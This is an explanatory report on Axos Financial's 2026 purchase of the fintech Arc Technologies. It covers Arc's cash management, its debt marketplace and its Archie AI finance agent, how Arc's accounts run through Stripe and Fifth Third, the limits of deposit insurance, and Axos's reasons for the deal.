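# Axos Financial's acquisition of Arc Technologies

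## Who are Axos and Arc, and what did they agree?

Axos Financial is an American banking group without branches. Arc Technologies is a San Francisco company that sells startups services for managing cash and finding loans, as well as AI software for finance work. On 7 July 2026 Axos announced that it would buy Arc, and it completed the purchase by the end of the month. Axos did not give a price in the announcement.

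The deal is easier to follow if you know how a bank differs from a company whose app only looks like a bank's. A deposit is money that a customer gives a bank and can claim back, either at any time or on an agreed date. It is a debt for the bank, which lends much of the money out at a higher interest rate than it pays the customer.

To take deposits as a bank, a company needs a bank charter, a government licence that also brings it under bank supervision. Axos Bank, the largest business in the Axos group, is chartered as a federal savings bank and is supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency that charters banks at the federal level. That supervision extends to ordinary business decisions. In 2026, Axos Bank had to ask the OCC for approval before it could take over a set of retirement deposits from Capital One, as its *Public Notice of Proposed Assumption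 of Deposit Liabilities* shows.

A fintech is a technology company that sells financial services, often without being a bank. A fintech with no banking licence can build the app, win customers and pass on their payment instructions, but a licensed bank has to hold the deposits. Arc never held a licence and relied on partners such as the payments company Stripe to move customers' money, according to The Next Web's *Axos buys AI fintech Arc Technologies*.

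### Axos

Axos started in 1999 as Bank of Internet USA and took its current name in 2018, according to StockStory's *Axos Financial’s (NYSE:AX) Q2 CY2026* (2026). It served customers through a website and had no branch network.

The parent company, Axos Financial, trades on the New York Stock Exchange. News reports differ on where it is based. Banking Dive places it in San Diego, where the bank has its headquarters, and the Associated Press' *Axos Financial* (2026) places it in Las Vegas, where the parent has its address.

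Axos Financial's *Press Releases* page describes three businesses under the parent:

- Axos Bank offers accounts and loans to consumers and businesses across the country.
- Axos Clearing does back-office work for stockbrokers and investment advisers, such as settling trades and keeping custody of securities. It looked after about $44.0 billion of assets at the end of March 2026. Those assets belong to the clients, so they come on top of the group's own balance sheet.
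- Axos Invest gives retail investors investment advice online.

The three earn very different amounts. The fullest account of the group's year is Garrabrants and Walsh (2026), *Axos Financial, Inc. (AX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the 30 July 2026 call with analysts held by chief executive Greg Garrabrants and chief financial officer Derrick Walsh. Garrabrants put the clearing business's profit before tax at $15.4 million for fiscal 2026 (1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026). Without a $21 million charge for a legal matter, it would have been $36.4 million. The whole group made $490.4 million after tax that year, so nearly all the money comes from the bank.

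Quartr's *Axos Financial (AX) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reports that profit was 13.3% higher than the year before, and gives total assets of $30.0 billion and deposits of $24.6 billion at 30 June 2026. Most reports of the Arc deal use a slightly older figure of about $29 billion, based on the $29.2 billion of assets Axos had at the end of March, the latest count when it announced the purchase. These totals don't measure what the group is worth, because a bank's assets are mainly the loans it has made and its deposits are debts it has to set against them. After all debts, a little over $3 billion remains for shareholders.

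Axos's revenue for the year was $1.48 billion, according to the Associated Press. This must be revenue after subtracting the interest Axos pays, because the same report lists $561 million for the last quarter alone before that subtraction. Most of the revenue is the spread between the interest borrowers pay and the interest depositors receive, which made up 87% of Axos's revenue over the past five years, according to StockStory's *Axos Financial’s (NYSE:AX) Q3 2026 sales top estimates* (2026). Fees made up the rest.

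A business like this needs a steady supply of deposits. Consumers and small businesses provided 57% of them at the end of June. Larger commercial and institutional customers who use Axos for cash and treasury management (services businesses use to control their cash, payments and employee permissions) provided another 20%. Axos already served many small companies, and Garrabrants told the analysts that it opens thousands of small business accounts a month.

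### Arc

Arc, founded in 2021, is much younger and much less visible than Axos. Co-founder Nick Lombardo was chief executive when it was sold and wrote the announcement to its customers. *Axos Financial buys Arc Technologies in digital push* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Arc has offices in San Francisco and New York City and lists seven investors: Atalaya, Bain Capital Ventures, Clocktower Technology Ventures, Left Lane Capital, NFX, Torch Capital and Y Combinator.

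Y Combinator gives very young startups money and coaching in return for shares. Companies from its programme are also among Arc's customers, and Garrabrants singled them out on the July call as clients that Axos was keen to serve. More broadly, Arc sold to technology companies and other fast-growing businesses, which may hold a large sum from investors, have few or no finance staff, and expect to borrow before long.

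Arc's size at the time of the deal is hard to establish. Lombardo's *Arc is joining Axos* doesn't give Arc's number of customers, the total cash they kept through Arc, its revenue or the amount it raised from investors, and Bacudo doesn't give these figures either. Private companies generally don't have to publish them, and a seller that leaves them out isn't necessarily hiding weakness. But outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether Axos bought hundreds of customer relationships or many thousands.

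Indirect evidence from the July call suggests that Arc is small compared with Axos. Garrabrants said that Arc was earning fees but was not profitable. Kyle Peterson, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, reminded him that Axos had called the purchase immaterial to its results. But Axos earns close to half a billion dollars a year, so Arc could be immaterial to its results and still have a respectable number of customers.

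### The agreement

Axos and Arc had signed a definitive agreement, which is a binding contract, by the time of the announcement on 7 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Axos Aims to Expand AI-Powered Financial Services With Arc Acquisition* (2026) reports that they expected to complete the sale within the month, subject to customary closing conditions. The legal buyer was Axos Nevada Holding, a subsidiary of Axos Financial.

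Axos Financial bought Arc, rather than Axos Bank, which holds the charter. The purchase put Arc in the same group as a bank, but it did not make Arc a bank or by itself move any customer's money. Lombardo told customers that their accounts, logins, terms and support team would stay the same, existing loans would continue unchanged, and their funds would remain where they were. He also listed planned benefits, including accounts integrated directly with a bank, all of which he said would come "over time". The announcement did not commit either company to a date for them.

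Axos completed the purchase quickly, around the middle of July. Garrabrants gave no exact date, but in his prepared remarks on 30 July he said it had closed "a few weeks ago", and later in the call he said "a couple of weeks". The transfer of retirement deposits from Capital One took far longer. Axos signed that agreement on 22 April, received regulatory approval in May and completed the transfer on 21 September. The Arc purchase was probably faster partly because Arc had no charter and no deposits on its own books, so the OCC had no deposit transfer to approve and Axos had no large set of bank accounts to convert before closing.

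The announcement did not give a price, and Garrabrants and Walsh did not mention one in their prepared remarks on the July call. The fiscal 2026 results do not include Arc, because the year ended on 30 June, before Arc joined the group. The balance sheet for 30 September 2026 is the first to include it. An acquirer records any amount it paid above the value of the acquired company's separate assets as goodwill, and records purchased software and customer relationships as other intangible assets.

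Axos's tangible book value per share gives a rough idea of how large those entries could be. It is what would be left for each share if Axos paid all its debts and treated goodwill and other intangibles as worthless. It rose by $1.72 in the quarter, from $50.96 at the end of June on Quartr's figures to $52.68 at the end of September on StockStory's. Axos had about 58 million shares, judging by its profit for the year, so every $100 million of new goodwill and intangibles would have cut the figure by around $1.70 if Axos paid in cash. Adjusted earnings for the quarter were $2.34 per share, about 60 cents more than the rise. That gap is not an estimate of Arc's price, because share buybacks and whatever Axos paid for the Capital One deposits, among other things, also affect the figure. But a price of several hundred million dollars would be very hard to fit into these figures, while one in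 the tens of millions or less fits easily.

### Axos's other recent purchases

Banking Dive counts roughly a dozen acquisitions by Axos in ten years, four of them (including Arc) in the ten months up to the Arc announcement.

The earliest was Verdant Commercial Capital, which leases equipment to businesses. Axos bought it in September 2025 for $43.5 million. Axos said Verdant writes leases of between $50,000 and $5 million in six specialised industries, and Garrabrants said at the time that he hoped to sell deposit accounts and other loans to the manufacturers and dealers it works with. Axos reported net loan growth of $1.6 billion for the quarter in which the purchase closed and credited Verdant for it. Garrabrants also listed Verdant first among the reasons for the rise in the group's non-interest income, from $131.1 million in fiscal 2025 to $233.6 million in fiscal 2026.

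Axos next acquired the deposits of Jenius Bank, a US online bank that belonged to the Japanese group Sumitomo Mitsui and was winding down. Axos Financial's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice that listed companies must file after major events, dates the agreement to 12 February 2026 and the completion to 2 May. Axos took on about $2.3 billion of consumer deposits in more than 56,000 savings accounts.

Because deposits are a debt, Axos was taking over $2.3 billion that it would one day have to repay. The seller therefore paid Axos cash equal to the deposits minus a negotiated premium, which was the price of the deal. In a single day, the purchase gave Axos a large sum to lend. Its deposits grew by 17.9%, or about $3.7 billion, in the year to June 2026, and the Jenius purchase accounts for about three-fifths of that growth.

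The Capital One purchase followed the same pattern with individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which are savings accounts and fixed-term certificates that carry tax advantages. Banking Dive reported a portfolio of $3.2 billion when the two banks reached their agreement in April. By completion in September it had shrunk to about $1.9 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Axos Bank completes $1.9B IRA deposit acquisition from Capital One* (2026), an automatically generated summary of Axos's filing. The summary gives no reason for the $1.3 billion drop. Many certificates could mature and many savers could move their money in five months, but 40% is a large loss to attribute to ordinary turnover. The summary also describes Axos as paying cash for the deposits, but Axos almost certainly received cash instead, given how the Jenius purchase worked.

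Garrabrants grouped Arc with Jenius and Capital One as the three "deposit-related" acquisitions of 2026. The label fits Arc only partly, because the deal also brought Axos a team of engineers, product developers and salespeople, along with the software they had built. The Jenius and Capital One deals included no staff or technology. Axos hoped to bring over the cash of Arc's customers, but that cash was held at other institutions when the sale closed, and Axos has not published the amount.

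## What does Arc's software do, and how much of it is AI?

Arc sells three products. Cash management gives a company accounts, payments and debit cards. The debt marketplace connects companies that want loans with outside lenders. The AI finance software, mainly an agent named Archie, answers questions about a company's finances. The AI mostly reads and explains records, while people and software that follows fixed rules move the money.

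A hypothetical startup has $2.4 million in cash, $100,000 in monthly revenue and $250,000 in monthly costs. It has two founders and a bookkeeper, and it uses all three of Arc's products over one month.

### Cash and payments

A startup keeps its everyday money in a Business account. It puts money it won't need soon in a Treasury account, which invests in money market funds and US Treasury bills. Partner institutions hold the cash, and Arc's dashboard shows the balances and transactions.

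The founders then link Arc to their accounting software. Crow's *How do I sync Quickbooks to my account?*, a help article for Arc customers, explains how to do this with QuickBooks, a common accounting program. The user picks Arc from a list in QuickBooks, enters one-time credentials, chooses how much history to import and matches each Arc account to one in the books. New transactions then copy across automatically through an ordinary data connection that doesn't use AI.

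Mid-month, a supplier sends a bill for $40,000. The company can pay it by wire or ACH transfer (the standard US system for moving money between bank accounts), both of which are free and unlimited according to Arc's *Cash Management* page. The bookkeeper can enter the payment but can't approve it. Resta's *Dual Approvals* explains that a company can also require a second administrator to approve any payment above a set amount. If the founders set that amount at $25,000, neither can send the $40,000 alone. A company with only one administrator doesn't get this protection, because that person's payments need no approval at any size.

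Arc offers little for handling bills. Founderpath's *Arc review* found no separate bill-pay product on Arc's site in October 2026, though Founderpath competes with the lenders on Arc's marketplace. Arc's *Banking Operations* help topics include guides to connecting outside bill-payment tools such as Bill.com, Ramp and Plooto.

Arc does make some transfers automatically. Resta's *How Do I Set Up Auto-Sweep for My Arc Account?* explains that an administrator can have Arc move a percentage of every incoming payment, such as 20%, into another of the company's accounts. Another rule keeps an account at a minimum balance by topping it up from the Treasury account weekly or every two weeks. These rules involve no judgement, so a top-up rule can't adjust for an unusually large payroll next week. Crow's *Simplify Your Finances with Auto-Transfers* recommends setting the minimum at twice what the company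 typically needs.

### Archie

Arc launched Archie on 16 September 2025, describing it as "the first CFO [chief financial officer] agent" for founders and finance teams (Arc, 2025). Archie is a chat inside Arc's app that only a company's administrators can use.

A founder might ask Archie how long the startup's money will last, which investors call its runway. If the startup has $2.4 million and spends $150,000 a month more than it takes in, its runway is 16 months. Beyond that division, which any spreadsheet can do, Archie interprets the question, finds the figures, chooses a calculation and writes up the answer with its method and sources.

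The choice of figures can matter more than the arithmetic. If last month's costs included a one-off $90,000 insurance bill, a calculation from that month alone would give a runway of only ten months. In *Archie*, Crow tells users to review the method and sources before any critical decision. The article also says Archie can answer other questions, such as what the largest expenses are and whether the company has paid any supplier more than normal.

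Arc has given different accounts of the data Archie reads. The launch announcement listed accounting, banking and spending data. In *Meet Archie*, Lombardo described an agent connected to the customer's accounting system and said it would cover more data later. Crow's article mentions only accounting software. An agent that reads only the accounting system will miss a bill that the startup's bookkeeper hasn't entered yet.

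The launch date of some features is also unclear. In *Meet Archie*, Lombardo promised alerts and custom reports by the end of 2025, but in *An Update From Our Founders*, published the same day, Lombardo wrote as if customers already had both. Arc's *CFO Agent* page now advertises both, including alerts about unusual spending, late payments and possible breaches of loan terms. The page lists no function for making payments.

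Arc hasn't named the AI model behind Archie. In a job advert for a *Senior Staff Engineer, AI*, Arc asks for experience with large language models, agents and retrieval. In retrieval, software looks up relevant records and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Arc probably builds on other companies' models, since the advert emphasizes applying and evaluating models more than training one from scratch.

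Lombardo promises that Arc never trains AI models on customers' proprietary data. But Arc's launch announcement advertised intelligence "refined on billions of dollars in transaction data". Arc doesn't explain what it meant by "refined". Both statements can be true if Arc used the data to test and adjust the software around the model.

At launch, every cash management customer could use Archie. Arc's *Choose the right plan for your business* now lists "unlimited access" to Archie as part of the paid Premium plan, along with higher investment yields and a lower marketplace fee. Arc doesn't list a limit for customers on the basic plan.

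The startup can also connect its own AI agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, instead of using Archie. Arc's *Developer Platform (API & CLI)* lets the agent read transactions, balances, cards, payments, invoices and investments, but not move money or change settings. A person has to complete the login, and Arc's *Connect your AI agent* guide forbids agents from asking for passwords. Arc also plans a connector for ChatGPT, Claude.ai and Slack, which will also be read-only.

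In this arrangement, Anthropic or OpenAI provides the AI model, and Arc supplies the data and some written instructions. The instructions show where an agent could make mistakes. Arc's command-line tool returns 25 entries at a time unless the user asks for more, so an agent that added up only the first batch would understate a busy month's spending. Arc therefore tells agents to fetch every batch before they calculate a total. Arc's invoices also don't show whether the customer has paid, so its instructions for tracking unpaid invoices tell the agent to compare invoices with incoming payments and infer which ones are settled. The agent could easily get this wrong when two invoices are for the same amount.

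### The debt marketplace

Our startup decides to borrow $1 million to extend its runway. It appears to meet Arc's requirements for venture debt. According to Founderpath, applicants must be based in the US and have at least $180,000 of annualised revenue, along with either six months of runway or positive cash flow.

Arc opened the marketplace in January 2024 for loans of up to $250 million. A startup fills in one application and connects its financial accounts. Arc's software arranges the data in a virtual data room, a secure online folder that lenders can inspect. It then compares the startup with each lender's "credit box", its criteria for borrowers, according to Arc's *The Scoop*. The startup chooses which lenders to meet. The lenders make offers and set the terms, and the startup compares the offers side by side and negotiates with Arc's help.

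Arc added AI to the borrower's side in March 2025 (Arc, 2025). The software assesses what size, price, length and structure of loan the company could qualify for, and lists lenders to approach. But matching still depends partly on people. Arc's credit experts hand-select the lenders, according to Arc's *Navigating the Debt Raising Process*, and when the marketplace opened, Arc promised each borrower access to a human specialist throughout the process.

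At that time, Arc also promised "indicative terms" within one to five business days. The small print in its launch post defines these as Arc's own prediction of at least one loan that the applicant would likely receive. The prediction binds neither Arc nor any lender. Don Muir, then chief executive, told Banking Dive that Arc could produce several "pre-qualified term sheets" within days, which sounds more like a set of offers from lenders. Arc offered $10,000 to qualifying startups that got no indicative terms, so it could avoid paying by making a prediction, even if the startup never got a loan.

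Signing up is free, and the borrower pays Arc a finder's fee only after accepting terms. Banking Dive reported the fee in 2024 as "1-2% monthly". On $1 million, that would be $120,000 to $240,000 a year on top of interest, though Arc calls the fee "small". "Monthly" may be a mistake, since a single charge of $10,000 to $20,000 is more plausible. Founderpath could find no published amount in October 2026. Arc earns nothing from the marketplace if the startup decides not to borrow, so it has a financial interest when its software recommends a loan.

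After the loan closes, the money can go into an Arc account under a control agreement, a contract that gives the lender rights over the account. Arc then automates the regular financial reports the lender requires.

Arc once sold lenders a larger set of AI tools for checking borrowers. In September 2025, before Axos bought Arc, it spun off that business as an independent company, F2, and Muir left to run it. Lombardo says Archie uses the same core technology. Arc's *General Disclosures* (2026) still list that technology, under the name "Arc Intelligence", as an Arc product, and its *For Lenders* page advertises an AI analyst that writes credit reports. How Arc and F2 divided the rights to the software isn't public.

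### Are "AI-native" and "agentic" fair labels?

The table sorts Arc's main functions by whether they read data, propose an action or carry one out.

| Function | Effect | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Show balances and transactions | Reads | Account connections |
| Answer questions about runway or spending | Reads | Archie or the customer's own AI agent |
| Warn of unusual spending or a possible breach of loan terms | Reads | Archie; Arc doesn't specify how much is AI and how much fixed thresholds |
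| Suggest a loan and lenders to approach | Proposes | AI assessment and Arc's credit staff |
| Send reports to a lender | Executes, without moving money | Automated reporting, which Arc credits to AI |
| Pay a supplier | Executes | An employee, subject to approval settings |
| Sweep income or top up an account | Executes | A fixed rule that an administrator sets |

Arc didn't build its product around AI from the start, which is what "AI-native" usually means. According to Founderpath, its first product advanced money to software companies against their future subscription revenue. Arc later added cash management and the marketplace, and Archie arrived four years after the company's founding. Without any of the AI, a startup could still use Arc to hold cash, pay suppliers and apply for loans. Arc's job advert describes the company as "building" the first AI-native cash management platform,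 which is a slightly weaker claim than already having one.

"Agentic finance" is a better fit, but only in a weak sense. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks, and Archie does that when it finds figures, calculates with them and writes a report. The Next Web also described Arc's agentic finance as software that "moves money", but Arc's automatic transfers follow the fixed rules described above. Arc explicitly bars outside agents from making transfers. It hasn't published the same ban for Archie, but it doesn't advertise any way for Archie to make transfers either. When Lombardo announced the sale to Axos, he listed "advanced AI-driven financial stack automations" among possible later additions.

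Meow Technologies, a rival, goes further. Its platform lets AI agents start payments, but by default a person has to approve each transfer, according to The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents*.

### How well does it work?

Arc hasn't published an accuracy rate for Archie, and no independent test of it has turned up. Arc says it developed evaluations on its own datasets but gives no results. Crow's help article answers the question "How accurate is Archie?" by saying that users can check the method and sources themselves. That is useful, but it doesn't show how often Archie is right. An answer can cite a real figure from the books and still be wrong because it used the wrong month.

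The evidence on time saved comes from Arc's press releases. In the launch announcement, Dominic Mirabile, who runs ReadyOn, an Arc customer, said Archie takes seconds to give answers that used to take hours. That may well be true for ReadyOn, but Arc picked the customer and didn't report how many others had the same experience.

Arc claimed that its borrower tools saved more than 100 hours and $100,000 a year, but didn't explain how it got the numbers. If both figures describe the same work, each hour is worth about $1,000, far more than most startups pay their finance staff, so the dollar figure probably includes something else, such as lower advisers' fees.

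Arc's figures on use are just as vague. In September 2025 it claimed "thousands" of technology companies as customers, but it didn't disclose how many of them use Archie. Muir told Banking Dive that the debt marketplace drew $500 million of applications within 72 hours of opening, but Arc hasn't published how much its customers went on to borrow.

The most specific results come from Arc's move of its customers' accounts to Fifth Third Bank, made through its payments partner after July 2024. In a Stripe marketing case study, *Arc builds the next generation of cash management*, Arc reported that the move took eight weeks and lost no customers, and that assets under management rose by more than 40% in the following three months. Lombardo credited the switch with greater customer engagement. These claims come from Arc and Stripe, a supplier promoting its own product, and other factors may have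 contributed to the growth. Archie did not contribute, because Arc made the switch before Archie existed.

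## How did Arc handle customers' money without a bank charter?

Arc never held its customers' cash. Stripe ran the everyday accounts behind Arc's app, and a chartered partner bank held the money in them. Arc's April 2026 disclosures, from less than three months before the deal, list each company involved.

### From Arc's screen to a bank

Suppose a client pays the startup from the previous section $50,000. The startup has given the client an account number and a routing number, the code that identifies a US bank, so to the client this is an ordinary bank transfer. The money goes to Fifth Third Bank, which holds it in an account marked "for the benefit of" Stripe's users. Such accounts usually pool many customers' money.

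Stripe Payments Company legally provides the account and records that $50,000 belongs to the startup. It works under state money transmission licences, which let companies that aren't banks hold and send other people's money. Stripe's *Treasury for platforms messaging*, a guide for companies like Arc, calls the product "stored value". It tells them not to describe it as a bank account or the money in it as deposits, because many states restrict banking terms to chartered institutions.

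Arc gets the balance from Stripe and displays it. When the startup pays a supplier, Arc passes the order to Stripe, and Stripe has Fifth Third send the money. Another bank, Celtic Bank, issues the debit cards, and Stripe services them. According to Stripe's *Integrate with Fifth Third Bank*, a card can draw on the same Fifth Third account.

Several companies can earn from the $50,000. Fifth Third can lend or invest it and collect the interest. Stripe charges for transactions. When the startup pays by card, the seller pays a fee, which the card's issuer usually shares with the processor and the fintech. Arc pays the startup a monthly yield on its balance and can change the rate without notice. Arc presumably funds the yield from a share of the bank's earnings passed on through Stripe, but the disclosures don't give the split.

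The yield is therefore a payment promised by Arc, not interest from Fifth Third. Stripe tells platforms in its guide to call such payments "cash back" or "rewards", never "yield", so that customers don't confuse them with interest. Arc still calls them yield in its disclosures, but makes clear that Arc pays them.

Arc worked with its banks through Stripe, so it could change banks without starting again. Its first partner bank was Evolve Bank & Trust in Arkansas. When Arc moved its customers to Fifth Third in 2024, they didn't have to sign new agreements or go through new identity checks, according to Stripe.

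The eight weeks Arc reported for the move probably don't cover every account. Arc's January 2025 disclosures still listed "legacy" accounts with money at Evolve, and only the 2026 version leaves them out. Stripe ties each account permanently to one bank, so a move means opening a new account with a new number. Arc may have kept the old accounts open to receive payments from clients who hadn't updated their records.

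### How far deposit insurance reaches

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when an insured bank fails, up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of ownership. A company is insured separately from its founders, so their personal savings don't count toward its limit.

Our startup's name isn't on the account at Fifth Third, so it relies on pass-through insurance, in which the FDIC insures the customer who owns the money rather than the intermediary. This coverage applies only if the money really belongs to the customer, the bank's records show that the intermediary holds the account for other people, and either the bank or the intermediary has records that identify each owner and the amount owned.

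If all three conditions hold, the startup is covered as if it had opened the account itself. The FDIC decides whether they hold only after a bank has failed, so Stripe lets platforms advertise accounts as "eligible" for pass-through insurance but not as "FDIC insured".

Any money the startup keeps at Fifth Third outside Arc can also count toward its FDIC insurance limit there. If it has $250,000 there through Arc and another $200,000 in an ordinary business account, the FDIC can add the two together and insure only $250,000 of the $450,000.

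The $250,000 limit on deposit insurance is low for a company that has just raised millions. Fully insuring a company's $5 million takes at least 20 banks, each holding $250,000. Most startups don't want to open 20 accounts, so they use a deposit network, which spreads one customer's cash across many banks.

Arc promoted its network heavily in March 2023, after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), where much of the startup industry kept its cash. Most of SVB's deposits were above the insured limit, and customers couldn't reach their money until regulators stepped in. Arc was signing up hundreds of new customers that week, according to Muir's *How Arc Supported Startups Impacted by SVB*. It offered them up to $5.25 million of insurance, with $250,000 at Evolve and up to $5 million through the network.

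By January 2025 the network's limit had fallen to $2.5 million, spread over up to ten banks, and the 2026 disclosures give the same maximum. A startup with $5 million could therefore no longer insure all of it through Arc. It could put the rest into Treasury bills, which are short loans to the US government that repay a fixed sum within a year:

| Where the money is | Amount | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
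| Business account at Fifth Third | $250,000 | Pass-through insurance |
| Network of ten banks | $2,500,000 | Deposit insurance at each bank |
| Treasury bills | $2,250,000 | The US government's promise to repay |

Arc's Treasury account, which includes the network and the bills, runs through a different set of companies. Arc Advisory, a registered investment adviser, gives the advice, and Atomic Brokerage provides the brokerage account. Pershing, part of the bank BNY Mellon, holds the securities and sends spare cash to the network's banks.

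The $2.5 million of insurance also depends on the customer. Arc leaves startups to check whether they already have money at any of the network's banks, and a startup that excludes a bank may lose some cover. Money on its way to or from the banks generally isn't insured.

Treasury bills don't need deposit insurance, because no bank owes the money. If the broker failed and the bills were missing, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) would cover up to $500,000. Arc's *How Bank Deposit Accounts are Protected* gives the same limit. SIPC doesn't cover a fall in price. A startup can spend cash in its Business account straight away, but if it needs money held in a bill before the bill matures, it has to sell the bill, possibly at a loss if interest rates have risen.

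Arc earned money from these investments too. In early 2025, some customers got investment advice from an outside firm, Atomic Invest, which paid companies up to 0.85% a year of the money invested by clients they referred. On $2.25 million, that would be up to $19,125 a year. Arc disclosed this conflict of interest. Its 2026 disclosures no longer mention Atomic Invest.

On the July call, Garrabrants told analysts that Arc had moved some of its customers' excess deposits into Treasuries and that "we're charging a fee". He didn't give the rate. A bank can't lend out money that its customers hold in Treasuries, so this cash is less useful to Axos than deposits would be.

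### What happens when the records disagree

Synapse Financial Technologies connected fintech apps to banks, roughly as Stripe does for Arc. It filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. The banks then found that they held less cash than the total balances in Synapse's records.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc.* puts the gap at $60 million to $90 million. The bankruptcy trustee, former FDIC chair Jelena McWilliams, repeatedly put it at $65 million to $95 million, according to Fintech Business Weekly.

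A shortfall like this can freeze every customer's money. If an app's customers are owed $100 million and the bank can find only $80 million, the bank can't safely pay any of them in full until it knows whose $20 million is missing. Synapse's customers lost access for weeks or months while the banks worked through the records, and many never got their full balance back.

Banking Dive reported that Evolve, which was also one of Synapse's banks, blamed Synapse's ledger, while Synapse's founder, Sankaet Pathak, blamed Evolve's technology. At the start of 2025, Evolve complained that three other banks in the arrangement, AMG, Lineage and American, had not agreed to share the data needed to work out who held the customers' money.

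Deposit insurance didn't help, because no bank had failed. The savings app Yotta had also advertised FDIC insurance to about 18,000 Californians before moving their accounts to Synapse's brokerage company, which had no such cover, according to FinTech Global's *Yotta Technologies fined $1m over false FDIC claims*. One customer, Nathan Flatt, had saved $500 a month for a pickup truck. Two years after the collapse, he still couldn't access his roughly $10,000, Banking Dive reported.

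Customers' best remaining hope is a federal fund for victims of financial companies that break the law. The CFPB sued Synapse for failing to keep adequate records, and in September 2025 the court approved a $1 penalty, which was enough to give the victims access to the fund. The bankruptcy case ended before the agency had set aside any money for them, according to American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims*. CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* lists $46,248,291 allocated to them on 28 November 2025.

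The $46.2 million for Synapse's customers is probably less than they lost. Fintech Business Weekly noted that the CFPB hadn't explained how it arrived at the sum, but the agency's *Civil Penalty Fund and Bureau-Administered Redress Annual Report* (2026) shows that the fund had only $47.3 million available at the end of September 2025. Under the fund's rules, money left over after the newest group of victims goes to earlier groups. Customers of the credit repair firm Lexington Law still had $694 million of uncompensated losses, and they got nothing in November. So the $46.2 million looks like nearly everything the fund had, regardless of how much Synapse's customers lost.

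Customers still had to wait for payment. In May 2026, the California DFPI's *Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026) said that the CFPB had not begun taking claims. In August, Synapse was still not on the CFPB's list of cases being paid out, *Payments to harmed consumers by case*.

Arc used Evolve too, but it reached the bank through Stripe, so its customers' balances were not in Synapse's ledger. Each Stripe account belongs to a single named bank, so there should be no dispute about which bank has the cash, as there was in the Synapse case. If Arc went out of business, Stripe would still have a record of what each customer owned. But Arc's customers depend on Stripe's records matching Fifth Third's, and they can't check that from Arc's dashboard.

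### What could change under Axos

Lombardo gave customers a list of five things that joining Axos could make possible over time. Only the first strictly requires a bank charter, though a charter helps with some of the others.

Arc hopes to offer demand deposit accounts (DDAs), which are checking accounts that let the holder withdraw money at any time, directly at Axos Bank. Each startup would have a claim on the bank in its own name. The bank's own ledger would settle any dispute about the balance, and the startup would no longer need pass-through insurance for that money.

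Arc could have stayed independent and offered such accounts by connecting its software directly to a partner bank, but Lombardo estimated that switching banks this way could have taken a year. Other fintechs have obtained their own bank charters.

Axos's ownership of Arc doesn't raise customers' deposit insurance limit. Moving a startup's main account from Fifth Third to Axos Bank replaces $250,000 of coverage at one bank with $250,000 at another. A startup that already had $250,000 at Axos would get no extra insurance by adding $250,000 there through Arc.

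Insuring $5 million would still take 19 banks besides Axos. Arc already arranges this through a broker, without a charter. A chartered bank can also use a reciprocal network, in which banks exchange customers' deposits so that each gets back as much as it sends out. Axos has some experience placing cash at other banks. At the end of June, partner banks held about $475 million from its securities business.

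**International transfers and other payments.** A company can send money abroad without a bank charter if it has money transmission licences. But US payment systems such as Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs for large transfers, are mostly open only to banks, so Stripe has to use a bank to reach them. Fifth Third's deadline for outgoing wires from Stripe accounts is 5 p.m. Eastern time, or 2 p.m. in San Francisco. With its own bank, Arc would have one fewer outside company to negotiate with over deadlines and limits.

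Commercial lending doesn't need a bank charter, though it may need state licences. Arc itself used to advance money to software companies. A lender without deposits must raise money from investors or other lenders, which usually costs more, so Axos's advantage here is mainly cheaper funding. Lombardo said the debt marketplace would continue to connect companies with outside lenders. If Axos starts lending there too, Arc will be helping startups compare its owner's loans with competitors' loans.

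AI software can sort transactions or prepare a payment regardless of who holds the cash. Arc already automates transfers between accounts at Stripe. A charter doesn't itself improve the software, although direct access to the bank's systems could let it do more.

When Arc announced the sale, it told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that it would give them plenty of notice of any change. Companies in the middle of raising a loan would keep the same team, and lenders would deal with Arc as before.

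The cash had not moved by 30 July, after the purchase closed. Garrabrants said that Axos first had to connect Arc's platform to its own systems and had not settled on a timetable. No public notice of changed accounts or terms has turned up since. Customers would notice a move to Axos more than the switch to Fifth Third, when Stripe remained the provider and the old agreements still applied. They would have to give a new routing number to everyone who pays them, and would probably need a new agreement with Axos Bank.

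## Why did Axos buy Arc?

On the call of 30 July 2026, Kyle Peterson of Needham asked how Arc would widen Axos's range of products and whether it would bring in deposits and fees. Garrabrants spent most of his long answer on what Axos couldn't offer its own customers, and discussed Arc's deposits only at the end (*Axos Financial, Inc. (AX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*).

### The gap in Axos's business accounts

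Axos had two products for businesses. It made the simpler one by adding checks and debit cards to its consumer account. The other was a full treasury management service, which took a company a long time to set up and required it to assign permissions to every employee. Some large companies use Axos as their main bank, and Garrabrants thinks the service is only a little behind those of the biggest US banks.

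Companies in between had no good option. Garrabrants described a business that likes Axos but now has three employees. The owner wants to give each of them a debit card and let them write checks without giving them unlimited access to the account. That requires some form of positive pay, in which the bank compares each check with a list of those the company has issued and flags any that don't match. The owner would also like more fraud protection and an expense management tool like the one the fintech Ramp sells. The simple account doesn't do all this, and the full service takes a lot of setup for such a small company. So the owner leaves, or keeps the Axos account and uses a second bank for anything complicated.

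The gap is plausible, since Garrabrants was admitting a weakness to investors. But he didn't say how many customers leave or how much money they take. Axos Bank (2026) reported more than 40,000 small business customers in May, and Garrabrants said it opens thousands of small business accounts a month. Even 2,000 a month would be 24,000 a year, which is a lot for a bank with 40,000 small business customers. Either the business is growing very fast, many customers have several accounts, or many accounts close. Only closures would support his explanation, and he gave no figure for them.

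Arc's debit cards and approval settings cover a good part of the example, though Arc offers little for handling bills. Garrabrants first said people might call Arc "TM Lite" (TM is treasury management), then called it "full TM". He then acknowledged that it may lack some functions of Axos's largest platform, but didn't name them.

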